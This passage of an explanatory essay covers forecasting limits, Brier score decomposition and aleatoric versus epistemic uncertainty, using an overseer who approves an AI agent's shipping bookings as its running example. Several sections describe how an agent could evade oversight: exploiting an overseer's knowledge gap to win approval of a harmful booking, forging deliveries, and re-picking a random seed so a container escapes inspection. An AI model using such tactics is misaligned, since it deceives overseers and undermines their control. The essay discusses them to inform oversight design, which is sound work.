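The designers meant the training to correct biases, but it worked almost entirely by making people more consistent. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their success more to discipline than to interpreting the news unusually well. They estimate that eliminating noise would cut an ordinary forecaster's Brier score by about half, and that eliminating bias and providing complete information would each cut it by about a quarter.

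These shares need careful interpretation because the value of removing one fault depends on which others remain. Satopää and colleagues average over every order in which the faults could be removed. In an extreme example they give, a forecaster with no information answers 0% or 100% at random. If the noise is removed first, the forecaster always answers 50%, which halves the score, and adding full information then brings it to zero. If the information is added first, it doesn't help until the noise is removed. Averaging the two orders therefore gives noise three quarters of the credit.

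The same thing happens with the real data. For untrained individuals, the shares for noise and bias add up to 79% of the error. But according to the model's formula, removing all of this group's noise and bias while leaving their information unchanged would eliminate only a little under half of the error. The rest comes from missing information, which includes both evidence the forecaster overlooked and evidence nobody could have had yet. The BIN model therefore cannot show how much of the error lies beyond an intrinsic limit, though it does show that better forecasters could remove a large part of it.

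Noise is also easy to reduce. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that averaging several people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets and more elaborate pooling methods also bring out information. The manufacturer could have three overseers score each large booking and take the mean. If none of them had heard of the ballot, though, the mean would be less noisy but would still contain the error they shared.

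### What the agent may know and the overseer may not

An intrinsic limit applies to the agent as much as to the overseer. Nobody could know on the day of the booking that a storm would form on day 21. The agent therefore could not have chosen the northern port because of the storm, or kept quiet about it, even though the storm may cost the manufacturer a great deal.

In the case of the strike, the agent may have read the trade press when the overseer had not. An agent that wanted the shipment to fail could then propose the northern port and expect approval. The overseer might also refuse a sensible booking from a well-meaning agent that proposed the more expensive southern port. A gap in skill can therefore defeat oversight in a way that shared ignorance cannot. Such gaps are no longer hypothetical, since the best specialised AI forecasters now score about as well as superforecasters, and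 well above ordinary people, on the index that Harford cites.

The argument has an exception, because an agent can know more than its overseer about its own next steps, however unpredictable the rest of the world is. The overseer who approves a freight forwarder with an editable tracking system fails to foresee the forged delivery because the forgery depends on what the agent will do.

The harm from the gap also depends on how the agent is trained. An agent rewarded for results can learn to exploit whatever its overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a MONA agent has no reason to learn strategies its overseer cannot follow, even if the agent understands them, because they would earn no extra approval and would probably have added drawbacks. For such an agent, the main harm from an unskilled overseer is that the agent never learns some good actions.

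AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts first took for a blunder, is the standard example of such an action. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Go players traditionally thought that line was too high to secure territory and too low to build influence. *Move 37*, an online reconstruction of the game, estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. AlphaGo judged positions with a neural network that predicted the winner, and it had improved by playing thousands of games against versions of itself.

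Go involves no chance or hidden information, so Move 37 is an unusually clear case of a skill gap. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how common such gaps are in a world with unpredictable events such as storms. It is also a poor reason for overseers to defer to agents. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the move could be trusted to be good because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward only approximates what the designers want, a baffling action that scores well may be a brilliant strategy or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people cannot reliably tell which.

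### Questions that somebody chose to ask

Superforecasters' results show that other people could have done better, but not that anyone could do better than superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues write that nobody knows how much further geopolitical forecasting can improve, and that some of their questions almost certainly contained uncertainty that no forecaster could remove.

They give the example of a question, opened in September 2011, on whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for such events over four months, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 1.44, the same as a constant forecast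 of 15%, and untrained individuals scored slightly better, at 1.31. Better forecasters could not have foreseen the stabbing, and their skill made their score worse.

The choice of questions also matters. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%, which leaves out both the obvious and the very unlikely. The 2024 study by Tetlock and colleagues shows how much forecasting skill can depend on the subject. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists clearly beat other forecasters on which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, but had no advantage on which borders would change, where errors grew two and a half times as fast with lead time. The samples were small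 (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and Tetlock and colleagues concede that their choices favoured finding some skill.

An overseer has to think of the questions as well as answer them. A tournament forecaster is asked "Will the dockworkers at the northern port strike before a given date?" and only has to supply a probability. The manufacturer's overseer sees a price, a carrier and a schedule, and must think of the dockworkers unprompted, along with customs rules, the forwarder's tracking system and anything else the booking might affect. Many of those questions would be easier than a tournament's once asked, because the answer is nearly certain. But an overseer who never thinks of the strike in effect gives it a probability of zero. The Good Judgment Project measured only how well people answered questions. People may differ as much in thinking of the right questions, which would widen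 the gap between a good overseer and a poor one.

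## The view that the limit depends on who is predicting

On the third view, an event is unpredictable only relative to a particular forecaster. It may become predictable if that forecaster's information, computing power or way of describing the world changes.

### Chance or ignorance

Statisticians and engineers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance, and study can't remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from ignorance, and shrinks as the forecaster learns more. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the toss of a fair coin as a clear example of chance. But a coin in the air obeys the laws of motion, so a toss that is random to someone calling it by eye might be predictable, before the coin lands, to someone with a fast enough camera and computer.

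Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. Uncertainty about the same storm could therefore be aleatory for a shipping clerk and epistemic for a weather service.

They still think the label matters, because several events can depend on the same unknown even though a careless model treats them as independent. Suppose the manufacturer books ten containers to the northern port, and the chance of a strike is 40%. If the overseer treats the ten delays as independent, the calculated chance that a strike holds up all ten is about 1 in 10,000. The correct figure is 40%, because all ten depend on the union's decision.

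Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, draw a firmer distinction. They hold that aleatory and epistemic uncertainty have different sources and fundamentally different meanings, but accept that the two are usually mixed. For example, engineers treat the wind on a building as random but estimate its statistics from historical records, so Li and colleagues call even the model of the random part epistemic.

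### Why nobody can tell how much error is left

Jiani Yan and Charles Rahal, social scientists at Oxford, object to calling any outcome "unpredictable" without adding "from this information". Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, break an outcome $y$ into the current prediction and four further terms:

$$y = \hat{y} + g_{\text{model}} + g_{\text{outcome}} + g_{\text{inputs}} + \varepsilon$$

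Here $\hat{y}$ is the current prediction, and the three $g$ terms are the corrections that would come from a better model, better measurement of the outcome in the training data, and better inputs. Only $\varepsilon$ is due to chance. In the shipping case, a forecaster might use a formula that handles labour disputes badly, learn from records that list strike delays as "congestion", or have no data on ballots. Each of these faults adds error that could be reduced.

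When the ship arrives, the manufacturer can subtract the prediction from the outcome, but that gives only the sum of the four terms. To isolate $\varepsilon$, the manufacturer would need a perfect model, perfect measurements and every relevant input, and it could not check that it had them. Yan and Rahal conclude that no one can know whether any reducible error remains, or how much. Martin and colleagues had the same problem with their Twitter data, and had to simulate a network to estimate the share due to luck.

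The wording of the question also changes $\varepsilon$. Yan and Rahal point out that it is easier to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections later, and that *whether* a person will have a child is a different problem from *when*.

By their argument, a large remaining error proves neither that chance is to blame nor that better data would help. But a manufacturer doesn't need certainty to decide whether to pay for research on port labour. If several rounds of better data had failed to improve its forecasts, it would have good reason to stop, even though this wouldn't prove that it had reached the limit. A machine forecaster couldn't always determine whether it had reached its limit by examining itself, either. Ganguly (2025) argues in *Dual Computational Horizons* that an algorithmic agent has no universal way to verify how far ahead it can predict.

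### Data from the wrong place

Machine-learning researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows that this definition contradicts the field's usual way of measuring it.

Young's example has one hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two places to collect data. At the first place, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. At the second, every observation equals the bit. A forecaster has data only from the first place and must predict an observation at the second. More coin flips would not help, but one observation at the second place would reveal the bit. The standard measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic because someone who knew the bit would have no doubt, while the standard definition does not count it as epistemic because more training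 data from the first place never reduces it.

Young concludes that uncertainty is reducible only relative to the kinds of data a forecaster can get. More of the same data would remove some of the forecaster's ignorance, but the rest requires data from elsewhere. For example, if an overseer estimates the risk of a strike from the records of thousands of past voyages, and none of them mentions a strike ballot, the overseer needs another source of data.

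A few useful records in a large pile help less than one might expect. If a fraction $\eta$ of the observations comes from the second place, the share of the uncertainty that remains on average after $n$ observations is

$$(1-\eta)^n$$

because the forecaster learns nothing until one of the useful observations turns up. With one useful record in 10,000, reading 1,000 records leaves 90% of the uncertainty, and reading 5,000 leaves 61%.

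Agreement among forecasters doesn't rule out missing information. Developers often train several models and use the disagreement between them to measure how much uncertainty more data could remove. Young proves that, under one common kind of training, this disagreement can vanish while the hidden bit remains completely unknown.

Other methods for separating chance from ignorance have worked poorly in practice. The review *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* reports a test of twelve such methods in which the estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, meaning that both estimates gave nearly the same ranking. The review also describes a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. Its uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible if it must reply at once, but reducible if it can think of another question to ask.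 The same applies to an overseer who may question the agent before giving a verdict.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, start from the decision instead, measuring uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action. The reducible part is the amount by which new data is expected to lower that loss. In the shipping case, the informed overseer expects to pay $47,500 by choosing the southern port. If that overseer could learn for certain whether the northern dockworkers would strike, the expected cost would fall to $43,540, so the information is worth $3,960. For the overseer who has never heard of the ballot and assumes a 2% strike risk, the same calculation gives only $468, so the overseer with the greater need to investigate has less apparent reason to do so.

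### The secret seed

So far the forecaster has lacked data. A forecaster can also have all the data needed and lack the computing power to use it.

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short secret number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one design, in which the program encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Anyone who has the seed can compute every digit, but without it they can do almost no better than guess the next one, however many earlier digits they have seen.

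Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits of output. The output's Shannon entropy, the classical measure of how much is unknown, is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that nearly a million bits are unknown to an observer with realistic computing power, meaning one whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed's length. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which requires functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

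An observer with unlimited computing power could normally identify the seed from a few hundred digits of output by trying every possible seed. But at a billion billion seeds a second, the search would take more than $10^{51}$ years.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure of information around this gap. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction methods an observer is able to use. The observer's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the average surprise under the best of those methods:

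$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that method $f$ gives to the true answer $y$ after seeing $x$. The *usable information* in $X$ is the amount by which it lowers that uncertainty:

$$\text{usable information} = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the uncertainty before the observer sees $X$.

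Suppose the overseer thinks the dockworkers are equally likely to strike or not. It then intercepts a long encrypted message from their union to its branches that reveals whether they will strike. The message gives one bit of usable information to someone who can break the code, but none to the overseer. Decrypting it would raise the overseer's usable information from zero to one bit, but would add no information in Shannon's sense, because a calculation cannot add to what a message contains. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's measure.

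Finzi and colleagues extend the idea by separating what an observer can learn from what will always look like noise. From all the programs that could predict the data within a time limit $T$, they pick the program $P^*$ that minimises its own length plus the average surprise it leaves. The length of $P^*$ is the *epiplexity*, or learnable structure, and the remaining surprise is the *time-bounded entropy*. A pseudorandom sequence has almost no epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy. A chaotic system can have a lot of both, because an observer who cannot predict its state far ahead may still learn how often it visits each state.

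Information about the source changes both quantities. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that produces imaginary market crises by fixed rules. A risk model can learn a lot from its output, but an observer who has the simulator's code may have almost nothing left to learn.

An AI agent can be in the position of the person with the seed. Suppose the manufacturer asks its agent to choose 50 of 1,000 containers at random for inspection, and lets the agent pick the seed. An agent that wanted to keep one container from being inspected could run the generator in advance and change the seed if that container was selected. The first seed it tried would leave that container out 95% of the time. The list would look random to the overseer, who could not tell from it that the agent had known the result beforehand.

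A more skilled forecaster would do no better here. The overseer needs to supply the seed after the agent has fixed the numbering of the containers. More generally, when the forecaster doesn't know the agent's own plan, the remedy is to make the agent disclose it or to take the choice away from the agent.

### Molecules and gas laws

The level of description matters as well. Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, disputes a popular reading of Stephen Wolfram's "computational irreducibility", the idea that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to simulate every step. Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises, replies that this depends on the question. Nobody can follow the chaotic motion of the air molecules in a room, yet the gas as a whole obeys a simple law:

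$$pV = nRT$$

Here $p$ is pressure, $V$ volume, $n$ the amount of gas, $R$ a constant and $T$ the temperature above absolute zero. If the sun warms a sealed drum of air on the ship's deck from 20°C to 40°C (293 to 313 kelvin), the pressure rises by about 7%. We can calculate this without knowing the position of any molecule. Physicists call this change of scale, from single molecules to the gas as a whole, coarse-graining. Weather forecasters use it when they predict a stormy month rather than a particular storm.

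The law works because the irregularities of many molecules cancel out. With $N$ independent parts, the typical relative fluctuation of the total is about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and a litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules. When people copy one another, the irregularities in their behaviour don't cancel out in this way. In Music Lab, a song's total downloads were a large-scale quantity, but they were hard to predict because early choices influenced later ones. A strike is similar, since dockworkers vote and stop work together.

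Sornette argues that even such systems give warning of large changes. As they approach a threshold, they recover more slowly from shocks and their parts move more closely together. A forecaster can then diagnose instability without predicting the date of the crisis, as a doctor recognises the risk factors for an illness. Sornette's group says it warned of the 2006 peak in US house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. These successes are encouraging, but judging the method's skill also requires knowing how often it gave false alarms.

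A coarser question is useful only if its answer is enough to make the decision. A company that ships 1,000 containers a season can budget for about 30 storm delays at the 3% rate, but a manufacturer with one urgent container still doesn't know whether its ship will be late.

### Limits that apply to every predictor

A strong objection to the claim that unpredictability is always relative is that a forecaster is itself a physical system, and some predictions would require measurements or calculations that no physical system could perform. One reader raises this objection in reply to the LessWrong post *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*. On the standard account of quantum mechanics, even a complete description of a radioactive atom does not determine when it will decay. Chaos can amplify such uncertainties to everyday scale, and if Lorenz was right about turbulence, it does so within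 a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes theoretical systems whose future would be unknowable even to a being that knew everything about the present.

These cases refute the strongest version of the view, that every limit on prediction depends on who is predicting. Yan and Rahal do not hold that version, since they accept that some outcomes may be genuinely random. They argue that a forecaster's failure does not by itself show why the forecaster failed. Showing that a limit is intrinsic requires a theory of how the system works. Physicists have such a theory for atoms and a less complete one for the atmosphere, but nobody has one for dockworkers.

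The table sorts four surprises from the shipping case by who could have foreseen them on the day of the booking. It uses the conventional estimates for weather, which put day 12 between the practical and intrinsic limits.

| Who could not foresee it | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | A storm that forms on day 21 | Spare stock, insurance, a booking that the manufacturer can cancel |
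| Anyone with today's data | A storm that forms on day 12 | Better measurements and weather models; until then, the same precautions |
| This overseer | A strike after a ballot that the trade press had covered | A better-informed overseer, or help for the present one |
| Everyone but the agent | Which containers a "random" inspection will miss, when the agent has picked the seed | A seed that the overseer supplies, or disclosure by the agent |

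## Telling luck from skill in scored forecasts

One late shipment doesn't show whether the overseer forecast badly or had bad luck. A long record might, because luck should average out. Suppose the overseer states a probability of delay for every booking, and the manufacturer later compares those probabilities with what happened. The manufacturer uses the comparison only to assess the overseer, not to set the agent's reward. It wants to know how much of the overseer's error a better forecaster could have avoided.

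### The Brier score and its three parts

The usual way to score such a record comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. If the forecaster gives event $i$ the probability $f_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score over $N$ events is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect record scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Mellers and colleagues used a version with twice these values.) For an event whose true probability is $p$, a forecast of $f$ has an expected score of

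$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when $f = p$, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The first term remains even for a forecaster who knows $p$ exactly, and Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls it the contribution of "irreducible randomness". The manufacturer could get its answer by adding up these first terms if it knew $p$ for each booking, but it sees only whether the ship was late.

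In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split the score using only what a record contains. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. In group $k$ the forecaster said $f_k$ on $n_k$ occasions, and the event happened in a fraction $o_k$ of them. Since $y^2 = y$ when $y$ is 0 or 1, the group's average score is

$$f_k^2 - 2f_k o_k + o_k = (f_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$$

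Let $q$ be the base rate, the fraction of all $N$ events that happened. Averaged over the groups in proportion to their size, $o_k(1-o_k)$ equals $q(1-q)$ minus the average of $(o_k - q)^2$. The whole score is therefore

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - q)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

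*Reliability* measures poor calibration, so lower is better despite the name. *Resolution* measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. *Uncertainty* is the score of someone who forecasts the base rate every time. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits into these three terms.

A forecaster beats the base rate only if resolution exceeds reliability. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives an example of one who doesn't. Six kinds of event are equally common, with probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. The forecaster gives the correct probability for the first five but says 100% for the last. Uncertainty is 0.210, resolution 0.029 and reliability 0.034, which gives a Brier score of about 0.215. Saying 30% every time would have scored a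 better 0.210, because the forecaster lost more from overconfidence about one kind of event than they gained from telling the six kinds apart.

A short record also makes the three parts harder to estimate. When Siegert simulated 250 of these forecasts at a time, the estimate of reliability was typically off by more than a third of its true value.

### Why the uncertainty term is not the intrinsic limit

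Foulley (2021), in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, scored a statistical model on 384 Champions League matches:

| Event | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 0.1849 | 0.0035 | 0.0644 | 0.2458 |
| Draw | 0.1849 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 0.1875 |
| Away win | 0.1700 | 0.0047 | 0.0505 | 0.2158 |

The model scored the same on home wins and draws, but it had real skill only on home wins. On draws, it barely improved on the base rate of one match in four.

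A forecaster can score below the "uncertainty" term, and Foulley's model scored well below it on home wins. The term is therefore not the part of the error that nobody could remove, although its name suggests that. Foulley describes it as variance that is "out of control", and MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calls it "intrinsic and unavoidable". They are right that a forecaster can't change how often home teams win.

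To see what the term contains, give each event its true probability $p$. The average of $p$ is $q$ (in a long record), and the average of $p^2$ is $q^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p)$. Subtracting one from the other gives $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = q - q^2 - \mathrm{Var}(p)$, or

$$q(1-q) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

Only the first part is irreducible. The second part measures how much the true probabilities vary from event to event, and a forecaster who knew those probabilities would have resolution equal to it.

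Suppose half of all bookings have an 80% chance of delay and the other half a 20% chance. The base rate is 50%, so uncertainty is 0.25. The irreducible part is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, and the variance of the chances is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. An overseer who always says 50% scores 0.25, while one who knows each booking's chance of delay scores 0.16, the best possible.

The uncertainty term also depends on how the questions are worded. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of 1,499 computer-generated questions, of which 29.1% resolved "yes". That makes the uncertainty about 0.21. Reversing a random half of the questions, so that "Will the law pass?" becomes "Will the law fail to pass?", would move the base rate to about 50% and the uncertainty to about 0.25 without making the questions any harder to answer.

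### Two worlds with the same record

The figure of 0.16 was irreducible only because we assumed in the example that 80% and 20% were the true probabilities. We can't be sure that the forecasts in a real record match the true probabilities.

In one hypothetical world, chance decides whether each ship is late, with a probability of 80% at congested ports and 20% elsewhere. In another, hidden facts about crews, cranes and cargo settle in advance whether each ship will be late, and the proportions are the same: 80% at congested ports and 20% elsewhere. The overseer in each world knows only whether the port is congested, and so gives each ship an 80% or 20% chance of being late.

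Both overseers are perfectly calibrated and score 0.16, with a reliability of 0, a resolution of 0.09 and an uncertainty of 0.25. Nobody could do better in the first world, but in the second a forecaster who knew the hidden facts would score 0. Nobody can tell from the records which world produced them, however long the records grow.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show where the difference lies by splitting the score into four:

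$$\text{expected BS} = \mathbb{E}[(f-c)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(c-w)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(w-p)^2] + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

Here $f$ is the stated forecast, $c$ is how often the event happens when the forecaster says $f$, $w$ is the event's probability given all the evidence the forecaster had, and $p$ is its probability given the complete state of the world.

| Source of error | Chance decides | Hidden facts decide |
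|---|---|---|
| Poor calibration, $\mathbb{E}[(f-c)^2]$ | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence the overseer had but did not use, $\mathbb{E}[(c-w)^2]$ | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence the overseer lacked, $\mathbb{E}[(w-p)^2]$ | 0 | 0.16 |
| Chance, $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ | 0.16 | 0 |

An analyst can calculate the first term and the sum of the other three from a record of forecasts and outcomes. An analyst who also has the overseer's evidence can estimate the second term by training a strong model on that evidence. Separating the last two terms would require knowing the complete state of the world.

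The second term can be large even when calibration is perfect. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half the events have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have a 10% chance. The forecaster has the evidence to tell them apart but always says 50%. The forecaster is calibrated because events happen half the time, but ignoring the evidence accounts for 0.16 of the 0.25 score.

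*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) generalises the problem by comparing real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a predictor's probabilities. If no efficient test can distinguish the two, observation alone cannot refute the predictor. Real outcomes can therefore appear random even when they are fully determined.

Records can still prove that an overseer could have forecast better, but not that its forecasts were the best possible. If the overseer scores 0.16 over a record long enough for luck to have averaged out, at most 0.16 of the error was unavoidable. If a colleague scores 0.10 on the same bookings, at least 0.06 of the overseer's error was avoidable. The manufacturer can conclude this only if it is sure that the colleague's lead wasn't luck.

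### How many questions it takes

Suppose every booking has a 60% chance of delay. One overseer says 60% each time and another says 70%. When a ship is late, the second overseer scores better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When a ship is on time, the first scores better by 0.13 (0.36 against 0.49). The first overseer's average lead per booking is

$$0.4 \times 0.13 - 0.6 \times 0.07 = 0.01$$

The standard deviation of that lead is $0.20 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.098$, nearly ten times as large. Over $n$ bookings the standard error of the average is $0.098/\sqrt{n}$, so for the expected lead to equal two standard errors the manufacturer needs

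$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.098}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 384$$

At one booking a week, that takes more than seven years. Even then, the observed lead falls short of two standard errors about half the time, because 0.01 is only the average lead. For an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors, the manufacturer would need about 775 bookings. With only 100 bookings, the worse overseer scores better if 66 or more ships are late, which happens about 13% of the time.

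These figures assume that both overseers forecast the same bookings, so that a run of bad luck hurts both scores. If each had a separate set, the manufacturer would need about 1,920 bookings for each overseer. *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) shows how much a shared set of questions helps. The scores of its two main models for forecasting the video game had a correlation of 0.944, which made the standard error of the difference between them about a third of that of either score alone.

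MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, gives a general rule. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by $\delta$, then over $N$ questions the standard deviation of the difference between their average scores is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}}$$

You can apply the rule without knowing the true probabilities. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 10 percentage points, the gap between their scores on 100 questions has to exceed 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

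MacKay applied the rule to a contest that York's mathematics department held on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay won with a score of 0.298, compared with about 0.327 for someone using only the historical frequencies of wins and draws. But the runner-up, who had copied the bookmakers' odds, was only 0.002 behind. MacKay estimates that a margin of about 0.02 is needed for near-certainty that the difference reflects skill, and concludes that the winner had probably been lucky. Among the top 15 to 20 contestants, the ranking was reliable only to within three to five places either way.

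When there are many contestants, winning is even weaker evidence of skill. Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which the contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best never won. The most accurate contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, so they received nearly the same score. The less accurate contestants' forecasts varied more, and among so many contestants, a few happened to err toward the actual outcomes.

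The effect weakened when Aldous made every contestant less accurate. It also depends on the contestants' errors being independent, and Aldous concedes that real forecasters, who read the same news, tend to err in the same direction.

*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, an article in the journal of the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulated a perfect forecaster against noisier ones. With 100 independent questions, even a fairly large gap in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. Questions in real tournaments can be related, like those about the ten containers that all depended on one strike. Related questions carry less information than independent ones, so real tournaments need more questions.

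A second tournament is a good check on the first, because luck doesn't carry over. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, which analysed two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, reports that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, as most of the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters did. This consistency is much better evidence of skill than a single win, but it shows only that some forecasters are better than others, not how close the best are to the limit of what can be predicted.

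### Letting a model forecast its own world

Researchers with a simulation of the system can try to estimate the limit directly. They run the simulation many times from almost the same starting point, treat one run as the truth, and measure how far ahead the other runs predict it better than the simulation's long-run average does. This gives the system's *potential predictability*, which they can calculate without observing how the real forecasts turned out.

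Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, demonstrate this with a standard equation for animal population growth. They ran it 1,000 times over 25 generations, with small random variations in the starting size, the growth rate and the number of animals the environment could support. In their first test, the forecast stopped beating the long-run average after 9 generations. Across other starting times, this limit averaged 16 generations, with a standard deviation of 12. They treat a model's potential predictability as the upper bound on how far ahead it can forecast, and its performance against real observations as the lower bound.

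The upper bound holds for the real system only if the simulated world is exactly as predictable as the real one. A shipping simulation without strikes would make delays look more predictable than they are. A simulation can also make the real world look less predictable than it is, and climate scientists appear to have found a case of this.

The North Atlantic Oscillation is a shifting pattern of air pressure that affects how mild and stormy European winters are. For many years seasonal models showed no significant skill at predicting it, and *Signal and noise in regime systems* (2019) reports that many scientists thought it inherently unpredictable a season ahead. Later models did predict it. The average of a model's runs matched the real winters better than it matched the model's own individual runs, which climate scientists call the *signal-to-noise paradox*.

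If this is right, the model's skill at predicting itself was not an upper bound. *A Bayesian framework for verification and recalibration of ensemble forecasts* (2015) makes this point and finds it very likely that the predictable signal was weaker in one such model than in reality. The gap looks even larger over several years. *What if modelled signals are too weak?*, by Smith, Dunstone and colleagues, estimates that the signal in models' decadal forecasts is about a tenth of its real strength. Smith reports that the average forecast for years two to nine correlated at 0.79 with observations, which implies it could account for 62% of the real variation.

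The strength of the paradox is uncertain because the records are short. *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in ECMWF subseasonal forecasts* (Roberts and Vitart, 2024) shows that some of the paradoxical combinations of statistics can arise only from sampling error. *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (Bröcker and Bach, 2025) extends the test to any forecast that a proper score can assess. It compares the skill a forecast would have if outcomes were drawn from its own probabilities with the skill it could achieve after recalibration. For seasonal forecasts of the oscillation, some of the paper's measures indicated an abnormality and others did not.

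The same comparison can be made for an overseer, but it only detects misplaced confidence. An overseer who says 80% or 20% expects to score 0.16 if those probabilities are right. The overseers in both imaginary worlds would get the score they expected.

### Agreement among forecasters

Where no simulation exists, researchers sometimes estimate the limit from how much people disagree. This works when the thing being predicted is itself an opinion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) considers programs that label the emotion in text. If 70% of annotators would label a sentence "anger", no program can match a randomly chosen annotator on that sentence more than 70% of the time. That ceiling is exact, but only for a particular population of annotators with particular instructions.

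Other researchers ask annotators for probabilities and calculate the lowest possible error from them. Biased probabilities distort the result, according to *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025). Annotators who hedge too much, for example, make the task look harder than it is.

The method is much weaker for future events, because forecasters can agree and all be wrong. Suppose three overseers who have not heard of the strike ballot each put the chance of a strike at 2%. From their agreement, the method would estimate an unavoidable score of $0.02 \times 0.98$, or about 0.02. If the chance given the public evidence is really 40%, their expected score is about 0.38, while a forecaster who had read the trade press and said 40% would have an expected score of 0.24.

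Disagreement is no better as a measure of chance, since it may be what the BIN model calls noise. Estimating the limit from a group's opinions assumes that its members together have all the relevant evidence and weigh it correctly, but whether they do is most of what the manufacturer wants to find out.

### Replaying the same start

The two imaginary worlds would be easy to distinguish if the manufacturer could send the same ship on the same voyage twice. In the world of hidden facts, the second voyage would always end like the first. In the world of chance, the two would end differently 32% of the time, because one of two independent voyages is late and the other on time with probability $2p(1-p)$. For outcomes $y$ and $y'$ from the same start,

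$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(y \neq y') = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

The irreducible part of the Brier score is therefore half the rate at which repeated voyages disagree with their originals. Repeating ten voyages would nearly settle whether the outcomes depend on chance, because if they do, all ten repeats would match their originals only about 2% of the time. An ordinary record could not settle this even with ten million voyages, because it contains no repeats.

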